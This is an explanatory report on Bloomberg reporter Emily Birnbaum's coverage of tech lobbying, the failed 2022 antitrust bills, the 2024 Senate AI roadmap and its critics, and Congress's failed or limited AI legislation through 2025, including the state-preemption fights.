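# Emily Birnbaum's reporting, the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and Congress's failure to pass AI law

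## Who is Emily Birnbaum, and how does a technology bill get through Congress?

Emily Birnbaum is a Bloomberg News reporter who covers lobbying in Washington, mainly by technology companies. During her time on that beat, Congress has repeatedly tried to regulate the industry, first over competition and then over artificial intelligence. The most ambitious competition bills failed in December 2022. Four senators published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. Birnbaum has written about the companies' part in both efforts, most recently in 2026, when she reported on the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

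Birnbaum covered technology policy at The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, and then for about a year at the technology news site Protocol. On 5 April 2021 she joined Politico to report on tech lobbying. Roush (2021), in *Politico hires Protocol's Birnbaum*, quoted her description of the job, which was to "laser-focus" on how some of the world's largest companies try to get their way in Washington. Bloomberg hired her for the same beat, starting 11 July 2022, according to Roush (2022), in *Bloomberg hires Birnbaum to cover tech lobbying and influence*. Her range has since widened, and her Bloomberg Government author page for October 2025 includes stories on insurers' spending during a government shutdown and on the crypto and tech money behind President Trump's ballroom.

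Two investigations from Birnbaum's first six months at Bloomberg give a good idea of how she works. *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), which ran in the Los Angeles Times, followed the campaign by Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta against two bipartisan bills. The other, for Bloomberg (2022), examined Apple's funding of a trade group for app developers. Both concern legislation that cleared a Senate committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate.

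### How a bill becomes law

A bill starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. The chamber then sends it to a committee with authority over its subject, which normally must approve the bill before the full chamber votes. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones get attention (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). The chair may hold a hearing with outside witnesses, but a bill can advance without one. The key formal step is the markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on.

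Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act on 18 October 2021. It would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over those of competitors that depend on the platforms. The bill grew out of a House investigation of the four companies, which lasted 16 months according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* and 18 according to Birnbaum.

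The Senate Judiciary Committee held its markup on 20 January 2022 and approved the bill 16 to 6. A day earlier the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had warned that the bill would raise prices and limit opportunities for small businesses. In early February the committee also voted 20 to 2 to approve the Open App Markets Act, which would have loosened Apple's and Google's control over their app stores.

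A bill approved in committee goes on the chamber's calendar, a list of measures eligible for debate. Many are never taken up. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes to the floor. In the Senate, the majority leader usually moves to take up a bill, but Senate rules set no time limit on most debates, so opponents can prolong debate to prevent a vote. Supporters can end debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), debate is limited to 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass.

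Senators can also debate the motion to take up a bill, so the leader may need 60 votes before the Senate even starts considering the text, and each round takes days of floor time. In 2022 Democrats and their independent allies held 50 of the 100 seats, so even with all their votes, the sponsors of the antitrust bills would have needed ten Republicans.

After the House or Senate passes a bill, the other chamber must pass identical text. If the versions differ, the chambers trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

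The American Innovation and Choice Online Act reached the Senate calendar on 2 March 2022, and GovInfo, the government's archive of official documents, lists no later action on it. The House version reached the House calendar on 21 December, less than two weeks before the Congress ended.

### Must-pass bills and the lame-duck session

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors who cannot get floor time therefore try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense authorization or a spending bill. This is now a common way to make law. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues examined 30 years of laws in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* and found that more bills today pass inside other measures than on their own. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson found in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020)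 that more Senate bills become law as parts of House bills than by themselves.

The vehicles often move in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Congress has held one after every election since 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) counts 49 regular spending acts that Congress enacted in those sessions.

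A bill needs more than a party leader's support to be added to a spending package. For *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) interviewed ten people with experience of the process, including leadership aides, committee staff and the Republican congressman Tom Cole. Party leaders make the final choice, but they rarely add anything the relevant committees have not cleared, and both parties in both chambers have to agree. Party leaders also consider whether an addition would gain votes for the package, or at least not lose any.

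The year-end spending package was the last route left for the two antitrust bills in December 2022, and they were not included. The package did include three narrower antitrust bills, which gave the competition regulators more money and resources. Reynolds and Hanson's account helps explain the result, though it can't prove the reason. The problem was a lack of votes. Senators from both parties had backed away during the year, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said the bills didn't have enough support. Committee clearance was probably not the obstacle in the Senate, since the Judiciary Committee's Democratic chair, Dick Durbin, and its senior Republican, Grassley, had both signed on to the platform bill.

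### The campaign against the antitrust bills

Birnbaum's December article, based on 45 interviews with lawmakers, congressional aides, lobbyists, experts and advocates, describes how that support faded. She had already covered the fight in September with a colleague. Their story, *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022), drew on nearly two dozen conversations and described lobbyists trying to stall until the November elections.

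The spending figures are the best-supported part of the investigation. Birnbaum reported that the four companies and their trade groups had spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years and given more than $5 million to politicians. AdImpact, which tracks advertising, put their ad campaigns at $130 million, mostly in swing states. Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022) had reported heavy spending against the platform bill in June. However, the lobbying figure covers all of the industry's work in Washington, and Birnbaum does not say how much was spent on these two bills.

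She also quoted senators on the record. Chris Coons, a Democrat, described "very forceful lobbying" and added that he sympathized with some of the companies' concerns. John Kennedy, a Republican, complained that Klobuchar was trying to force-feed her colleagues. According to Birnbaum, Kennedy later told allies he no longer supported the platform bill. GovInfo still lists him among its 13 co-sponsors, so anyone using only the official record would count him as a supporter to the end. Interviews can reveal such a change, but readers have to take this one on trust because Birnbaum does not identify the allies. They also have to trust her account of the unnamed congressional aides who told her they had received more outreach on these bills than on any others in years.

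Birnbaum's December article quotes no reply from any of the four companies, but it summarizes their argument that the bills would wreck Google Search and Amazon Prime, expose phones to hacking and weaken national security. Two of their trade groups had responded on the record in September. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the bill would already be law if it had enough votes. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association predicted that senators facing an election would turn to issues voters cared about more than tech regulation.

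It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to the failure. Birnbaum opens by calling the effort "the victim of an epic lobbying campaign", but later she also cites partisan gridlock, personal animosity, bigger legislative priorities, Schumer's inaction and Klobuchar's perceived inflexibility. Klobuchar's office responded to the criticism of her inflexibility by saying it had made more than 150 changes to her legislation.

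One episode shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In spring 2022 several scholars of internet law, a few of them with Google funding, warned that the platform bill might make it harder for companies to take down misinformation and hate speech. Four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar for changes. She would lose Republicans if she agreed and the Democrats if she refused. Google's money may have helped the argument gain support, but the two parties already disagreed about how platforms should police speech, and a bill that needs 60 votes is hard to pass without support from both.

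The evidence on advertising has a similar gap. Ads ran heavily in New Hampshire and Arizona, and Democratic senators from those states, Maggie Hassan and Mark Kelly, urged Senate leaders to delay a vote until after the elections. Birnbaum writes that the ads had "served their purpose", which is a reasonable inference from the order of events, but she quotes neither senator giving the ads as a reason. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further, asserting that the ads had slowed the bill. It cited a Bloomberg estimate of more than $120 million in attack ads, but a spending estimate alone can't show that the ads had that effect.

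The central dispute was whether the legislation had 60 votes. In March, Schumer's office pledged to bring it to the floor but told its advocates to prove they had the votes. In July, Schumer told donors they did not. The sponsors insisted they did, and Grassley at one point counted 20 Republican votes. Birnbaum mentions that Schumer's daughters worked for Amazon and Meta but does not claim that this affected his decision. Because the Senate never voted, nobody can be certain who was right.

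### Apple and the App Association

The second investigation is narrower and easier to check. The App Association (ACT) presents itself as a voice for thousands of small app developers. Its president, Morgan Reed, has spoken for it in Congress, including before a House antitrust subcommittee (Reed 2019, *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2*) and a Senate panel (Reed, *Competition in Digital Technology Markets*). On 19 September 2022, Birnbaum reported that most of the group's money came from Apple, which was not a member.

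ACT confirmed that Apple supplied more than half of its funding but would not give an exact figure. Disclosure filings show that contributions from all donors exceeded $9 million in 2020, so if Apple's share was similar that year, it gave at least $4.5 million. Birnbaum opens with the stronger claim that Apple provided the "vast majority" of the funding, citing four former employees who asked not to be named because they were discussing internal matters. They also made the more serious charge that Apple had a dominant behind-the-scenes role in shaping the group's positions.

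Some of what she found fits their account. ACT's executive director had been an Apple lobbyist, Apple staff gave presentations during the group's annual trips to Congress, and ACT opposed the Open App Markets Act on the same privacy and security grounds as Apple. This doesn't show that Apple gave orders, since a group of developers could share Apple's view. One ACT member told Birnbaum he saw nothing unreasonable in having a large donor whose position also suited the small ones. Rick VanMeter, the main critic she quoted on the record, also had an interest in the dispute because he ran the Coalition for App Fairness, a rival group whose members included Epic Games and Spotify, both opponents of Apple.

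Apple declined to comment. Reed said the idea that ACT was a front for Apple "doesn't pass the laugh test". He and other executives said they took Apple's positions into account but based their policies on what members wanted. Reed acknowledged that the group had fewer active members than the 5,000 developers and device companies it claimed on its website to represent.

Lawmakers reintroduced the Open App Markets Act in June 2025, and The App Association published a statement from Reed about the reintroduction. That April, Birnbaum had reported that Meta and a group of app makers had organized in Washington to fight Apple and Google, according to Fortune's list of her stories. Three years earlier, Meta had sided with the two companies against the platform bill.

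## What did the 2024 Senate roadmap propose, and why did advocates call it thin on safeguards?

In May 2024, seventeen months after the antitrust bills failed, Schumer and three other senators published a plan for AI. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* is a 31-page list of nonbinding recommendations, most of them to Senate committees. The four senators, Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Schumer had brought them together in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and they spent much of the following year listening to outsiders.

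### The AI Insight Forums

The senators gathered most of their input in nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, between 13 September and 6 December 2023. More than 150 executives, academics, union leaders and advocates took part. Every senator could attend, and Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 went to at least one forum. But MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that only the four hosts could ask questions.

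The first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and the heads of unions and civil rights groups. Schumer asked everyone whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and said afterwards that "every single person raised their hand", according to Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*. Agreeing was easy because he hadn't asked about any particular rule. At the eighth forum, on long-term risks, some participants were very optimistic and others feared severe harm, but they mostly agreed that more research was needed.

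According to the senators' summary of the second forum, all the attendees wanted federal spending on AI research to reach at least the level a national commission had recommended in 2021. That figure became the most specific item in the roadmap.

### What the roadmap recommends

The roadmap covers eight areas: innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations. A few concern a specific sum of money or bill, but most ask a committee to consider a subject.

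The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development. The figure came from a commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 and proposed doubling that amount every year for five years, which gives $32 billion. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* that spending had reached only about $3 billion by fiscal 2023, so the senators were asking for roughly ten times as much. Because Congress had capped spending for the next two years, the senators proposed emergency appropriations to close the gap.

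Jalonick's story for the Associated Press misreported the figure as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual amount. The senators reprint the commission's schedule of $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after that. They gave no figure for defense spending, though Schumer told reporters it would probably be about as large.

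Part of this money would pay for safety work, including AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, and its new AI Safety Institute, as well as research on privacy and security. Most of the rest would go to general research, chips, prize competitions and government computer systems.

The roadmap names six bills, and as it describes them, none would limit what an AI company may build or sell. The senators directly ask Congress to pass only one, the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a shared national resource for AI research. They cite two others as models for prize competitions. A fourth would let small businesses spend federally backed loans on software, and a fifth would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the jobs that automation destroys and creates. The senators endorse only the section of the sixth bill that would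 require a study of gaps in financial regulation.

Most of the safeguards are in the requests to committees, which are usually worded cautiously. The senators want existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply to high-impact uses of AI, such as in health care, housing and finance, and they ask committees to look for gaps in those laws. Any new requirements on high-risk uses would be "case-by-case" and only "if necessary". Frazier (2024) points out in *The Road to Regulating AI* that the roadmap doesn't make clear what counts as a high-impact use.

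The roadmap recommends that committees "consider whether there is a need for additional standards" to hold companies liable for harm. Committees should also work out what circumstances "would warrant a requirement" to test systems before release. In the meantime, the senators encourage companies not to release systems that fail to meet industry standards. All nine recommendations on transparency and copyright begin with "consider", "review" or "evaluate", and any resulting disclosure rules should "not inhibit innovation".

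The workforce section calls for legislation on retraining and for ideas about how to respond if AI displaces many workers. The two-paragraph elections section encourages companies and committees to develop watermarks for AI-generated election content but mentions no specific bill. Yet on the day the roadmap was released, the Senate Rules Committee approved three election bills, including one to ban deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections. These bills contained the firmest AI rules then moving through the Senate, and Schumer strongly supported all three, but the roadmap did not include them.

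A few passages are stronger. The senators support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and list what it should cover, though they don't choose among the bills on offer. They ask for legislation to ensure that the law against child sexual abuse material covers images made with AI. They also suggest considering a ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behavior. In the national security section, they ask committees to decide when the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does nuclear weapons data.

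The roadmap's proposals are all advice, including the request for money. But the senators had settled more about the spending than about most of the safeguards. They gave the Appropriations Committee a target and a list of programs, while only posing a question to the committees responsible for liability or testing.

### How Bloomberg covered the roadmap

Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) appeared on the day of the roadmap's release. The published copy is signed only "Bloomberg News". Birnbaum has no confirmed byline on it or on any other story about the roadmap, so it can't count as her work.

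The story opens with protecting Americans from AI's risks, but it gives more attention to the $32 billion and competition with China. Schumer, the only person it quotes, said the money would "cement America's dominance in AI". Bloomberg thought the China argument might help the plan in Congress, because hostility to Beijing was one of the few things the parties shared. Weeks earlier, the two parties had passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

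Bloomberg was otherwise doubtful, saying the recommendations, "especially on funding", would be hard to enact in a bitterly divided Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson was under pressure from conservative Republicans to cut spending, lawmakers had a poor record of regulating new technology, and it was an election year. Funding looked like the most solid part of the roadmap because it had a precise figure that showed committees what the senators wanted, but that didn't make it easier to win votes.

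Bloomberg also compared the plan with the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March. The European law bans AI that detects emotions in workplaces and schools, and limits the use of AI in decisions such as sorting job applications. The roadmap makes no recommendation on either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, drew the same contrast and found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document.

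Bloomberg's story contains no reaction from advocates. They made several separate complaints, some better founded than others, in statements released that day and over the following week.

### "Send to committee to consider"

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the research institute AI Now, said at a roundtable that she had not found many legislative proposals in the roadmap. "I did read a lot of 'send to committee to consider,'" she said, according to The Hill. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, who had taken part in the forum on AI risks, called it "a warmed-over white paper". *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes her statement among many others.

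The roadmap's text largely supports the advocates. There are exceptions, such as the privacy law, but the roadmap contained no new rule that a company could start preparing to follow. By contrast, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had already drafted a model bill with provisions that Congress could vote to accept or reject. The bill would ban algorithmic discrimination, require companies to test systems for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation.

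Schumer replied that the committees had always been the next step. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said, and predicted that Congress could pass some bipartisan bills before the end of the year. According to Sprunt (2024) of NPR, he had also ruled out a single large AI bill, preferring to let each committee act when it was ready.

He was right about the procedure, but that doesn't explain why the roadmap is so uneven. A committee also handles spending, and the senators still gave it a dollar figure. They could also have proposed a rule on testing or liability to the other committees.

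Young gave a better explanation when he told reporters, "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness." The quote comes from *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a Washington Post story preserved by Digital Arizona News. Two Democrats and two Republicans could agree to spend more on research, but apparently not on what companies should have to do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended the innovation forum, objected that embracing vagueness amounted to accepting the status quo.

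Young also defended the document's scope, calling it the "most comprehensive and impactful" set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued, in a statement that appears in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. "Comprehensive" is a fair description, since the roadmap covers topics as varied as bioweapons, local news and space debris, but it was too early to call the recommendations impactful on the day they came out.

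Kak and her co-director, Sarah Myers West, made a more serious accusation in a joint statement, calling the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum away from regulation. The timing gives them some support, since the roadmap came out more than five months after the last forum, with less than eight months left in that Congress and an election due before it ended. However, the forums did not stop committees from writing bills, as the Rules Committee's vote showed, and we can't tell from the dates whether anyone intended the delay.

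### Bias and civil rights

Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* quoted two civil rights advocates. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and had attended the first forum, welcomed the roadmap as a beginning but said its focus on industry overshadowed the harm that AI was already doing to people seeking homes, jobs and education. Rashad Robinson of the racial justice group Color Of Change, who had attended the forum on privacy, said the roadmap showed that Schumer was "not taking AI seriously".

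Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted the word "bias" three times in the roadmap, including two in the appendix. His count is correct if "biased" is included. Nik Marda of Mozilla correctly noted that "space debris" appears just as often. Word counts are a crude measure because one firm sentence could provide a stronger safeguard than a dozen mentions of bias.

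The roadmap's main sentence on bias is tentative. The senators acknowledge "that some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning that a system may harm one group more than another. They then ask committees to explore how AI may affect groups differently, "both positively and negatively". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that errors in tenant screening and barriers in hiring were already well documented. The roadmap asks committees to look into housing but doesn't mention software that screens job applicants.

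Wiley and Robinson's argument is weaker if they mean that civil rights are missing. The same section would have regulators get the information they need to enforce existing law. It adds that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque system "may be unacceptable". If enforced seriously, that could matter a good deal to a bank or a landlord. Wiley also overstated the case in telling Roll Call that the framework was almost solely about investment to bolster Big Tech. The innovation section fills a little over four of the sixteen pages of recommendations, and most of the money would go through public agencies.

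A spokeswoman for Schumer said he agreed with the critics' goals and would work with them as committees wrote legislation. His own language was also stronger than the roadmap's. On the Senate floor he said that many large AI systems "have bias built into them", while the roadmap he had just published describes this as a concern of "some" people. According to *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, he met the chairs after the release and urged them to approve bills that would, among other things, curb harmful bias. The difference suggests that the roadmap was worded cautiously to keep it bipartisan, though none of the four senators has said so about this passage.

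Roll Call also criticized the roadmap for not mentioning extinction risks. The roadmap doesn't use the word "extinction", but its introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios" and its appendix describes a discussion of catastrophic and existential risks. The senators also ask committees to assess the likelihood and dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. As with bias, they raise the subject but leave others to decide the policy.

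### Industry's part in the forums

Nicole Gill, who runs the advocacy group Accountable Tech, blamed the process. In *Accountable Tech Statement on Senator Schumer’s AI Roadmap*, Gill (2024) called the closed forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" and said the industry had played an outsized role in the roadmap and in delaying legislation. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Sam Altman and tech lobbyists had written it.

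A coalition of critics developed the argument five days later in a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which Friends of the Earth wrote with a dozen other groups. EPIC (2024), a privacy organization among them, counted 53 organizations and advocates behind the release. The report linked to 206 sources on the harms of AI and called for enforceable laws on eleven subjects, including immigration, labor, competition and climate change. The groups declined to analyze the roadmap in depth, calling it futile to engage with the product of such a process.

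According to the coalition, 41% of forum participants had ties to the tech industry. The senators' list of participants shows that the balance varied by forum. At the first forum, which got the most attention, 16 of the 31 people listed came from technology companies, counting Bill Gates. At the workforce forum, five of the fifteen were union officials. Attendance figures don't show who had the most influence, and because the meetings were private, outsiders can't check who persuaded whom. This is a good reason to object to private meetings, but it also means Gill's claim about the industry's role remains an inference.

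Some details of these complaints are wrong. Greer complained that Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon had received far more air time than human rights groups, but the list contains nobody from Amazon. The coalition asserted that the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law enforcement technology, but Cathy O'Neil and Surya Mattu were there. The shadow report itself cites O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms and Mattu's investigation of racial bias in software that predicts crime.

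Greer was more accurate about what the roadmap leaves out. It contains almost nothing on the risks of AI in policing or immigration enforcement, and its one recommendation about law enforcement is to expand the use of data analytics against drug trafficking. Greer was also right that it has no serious discussion of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. One recommendation is for committees to investigate how open and closed models differ, so the Post story was wrong to report that the document didn't mention open source at all.

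The industry's reaction gives the critics some support. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, praised the roadmap and promised to help "bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its focus on innovation. Todd O'Boyle of the industry group Chamber of Progress was pleased that the roadmap did not call for a single federal AI regulator. Venkatasubramanian thought it telling that groups opposed to any AI rules were celebrating.

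Support also came from outside the industry. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* backed the privacy law and protections for patients as well as the funding for NIST, and commended the senators for consulting widely. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, called the roadmap an "important start". Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had taken part in the forums, described it as an important step and also supported many of the shadow report's goals.

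Some people who wanted light regulation also disliked parts of the roadmap. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, approved of the investment in skills but objected to the proposals for export controls and for classifying powerful AI systems. He thought they catered to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Lobbyists would probably have left those proposals out if they had written the roadmap.

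## Why did the committees' AI bills not become law?

Several committees approved AI bills in 2024, as Schumer had said they would. The Senate Rules Committee first approved three bills on elections. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees later approved others on research, technical standards and a permanent AI safety institute. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Most Republicans on the Rules Committee opposed the stronger election bills, and a few Republican senators kept the safety institute out of the year-end packages. Since then Congress has argued mainly about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as preemption.

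### The three election bills

Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, sponsored all three bills. The mildest, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, would have required the federal Election Assistance Commission to write a report for election offices on the risks of AI. NACo's *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation* explains that the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclosure in political ads made substantially with AI. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned distributing deceptive AI-generated audio or video of candidates for federal office.

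On 15 May the committee approved the first bill 11 to 0 and each of the others 9 to 2, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar. The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* reported wider opposition than those counts show, with most of the committee's Republicans against the two campaign bills. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in the full Senate, so they would have needed nine Republicans to end debate.

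Klobuchar said 14 states had already passed some form of labeling rule for AI content, but "we cannot rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary commitments" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). A year later, people who wanted to stop the states from regulating AI made the same complaint about a patchwork.

Axios (2024) reported that Schumer backed the bills and wanted to move each AI bill as it gained momentum. These three never gained enough momentum. On 21 October, Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) noted that Congress had yet to pass any significant AI legislation. The 2024 election took place about two weeks later, and the three bills lapsed in January.

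The first bill had unanimous support in committee and only called for reports, so Republican opposition doesn't explain why it didn't become law. It may have been too minor to get floor time, which Schumer controlled, or to be included in a larger bill.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Committee's Future of AI Innovation Act had much broader support. It would have made the AI Safety Institute at NIST permanent. The institute's job was to design voluntary standards, including for red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on an AI system to find its weaknesses. President Biden had created the institute through an executive order that Donald Trump was promising to repeal, so the institute might not last without a law. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, sponsored the bill with Todd Young, one of the four senators behind the roadmap. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte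 and Democrat Ted Lieu had their own version.

AI companies including Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an October letter asking Congress to pass the legislation before the end of the year, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Mike Rounds, another of the roadmap's authors, cosponsored the Senate bill after the election. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would pass, perhaps as part of the annual defense authorization bill.

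Some supporters doubted that the bill would change much. The institute was running on a $10 million grant, and neither version of the bill included dedicated funding. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House's AI task force, had some hope for the AI bills that the Science Committee had approved, but he said that without more money they would be "just noise."

The main opponent was Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. During the markup he proposed replacing the whole text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it. No other senator supported him, but Axios reported that he and a few other Republicans later kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. His position on the committee helps explain how, since such additions normally need committee clearance.

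Cruz said he saw the bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. Young replied that nobody had ever raised "a substantive objection" to his bill, and offered to rename or edit it. The bill's text supports Young, since the institute's standards were voluntary. But other Republicans had doubts too. Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour*, published just after the election, mentions concerns that the institute's remit was too broad. Opposition from the largest AI companies can't explain why this bill failed, because several of them had asked for it.

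### The year-end collapse

Before the election, congressional leaders were considering a lame-duck package to support AI research and promote guidelines for the technology. Then Republicans won the presidency and the Senate and kept the House. In December, Schumer said on the Senate floor that he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that after the election Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work.

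Republicans say the bills were bad policy, and Cruz had tried to gut the most prominent one before the November election. After it, Republicans also had little reason to hurry, because in a few weeks they would control both chambers and the White House and could write AI legislation on their own terms. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had predicted in Roll Call that they might "hit pause" for this reason.

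Both accounts can be true, because Schumer was describing what Senate Republicans did and Cruz was explaining why. However, the evidence for a deal with Johnson is Schumer's own statement, and he leaves out the months before the election when he ran the Senate and the election bills were pending.

The last bill to which the AI bills could have been attached was a stopgap to keep the government open, which House Republicans introduced on 17 December. It included limits on American investment in Chinese technology and the Take It Down Act, a bill on intimate images that the Senate had passed earlier that month. Axios reported that it left out the other bills to regulate AI that their sponsors had fought for.

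A day later Elon Musk and Trump came out against the stopgap. Johnson's second version failed in the House, and the third, which became law on 21 December, left out the technology measures, according to *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025). So Musk and Trump's intervention delayed the Take It Down Act, but the safety institute provision was already missing from the bill they opposed.

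Congress did pass the defense authorization on 18 December with some AI provisions. These set up pilot programs in biotechnology and manufacturing, AI courses for the military and a working group with allies. They also required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them, a question the roadmap had also raised. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* concluded that none of this would "substantially regulate the use of AI".

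### What Congress did enact

Sponsors had to reintroduce the Take It Down Act in the new Congress, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. The act shows that Congress could agree to restrict AI when the harm was specific and both parties wanted to stop it.

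A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated in February 2026, lists it as the only AI law enacted, but the tracker covers only selected topics. The defense authorization that Congress passed in December 2025 also has AI rules, which Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called "very limited guardrails". Under these rules, intelligence agencies must evaluate the safety, efficacy and fairness of the AI they use, and agencies can't make vendors alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint.

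Congress did restrict one kind of AI abuse and set some rules for the government's own AI systems. But it failed to pass a general law on what companies must do before they release powerful AI, or on who is liable when it causes harm.

### Preemption in 2025

The new Republican majority's first big push on AI was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in spring 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget bill. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority rather than 60 votes. The moratorium therefore had to comply with the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions that aren't mainly about the budget.

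Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the proposal to fit the Senate's budget rules. States would have had to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, but the proposal's opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

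Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that Cruz's text would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of votes on 1 July, and Blackburn joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the provision. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting against.

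Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, was among the 99 who voted to strike the provision. It had no chance by then, so senators who liked the idea lost nothing by voting against it. The Cruz-Blackburn dispute is better evidence of how hard preemption was to pass, because it shows that Republicans could not agree on which state laws to spare.

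Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws that December, this time through the defense authorization bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push, and several large AI companies supported it. The provision would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm caused by their products, and some versions would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards. Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in".

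On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funds for states that had them. The Senate had removed a similar condition in July. Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone, which had been one of Blackburn's concerns.

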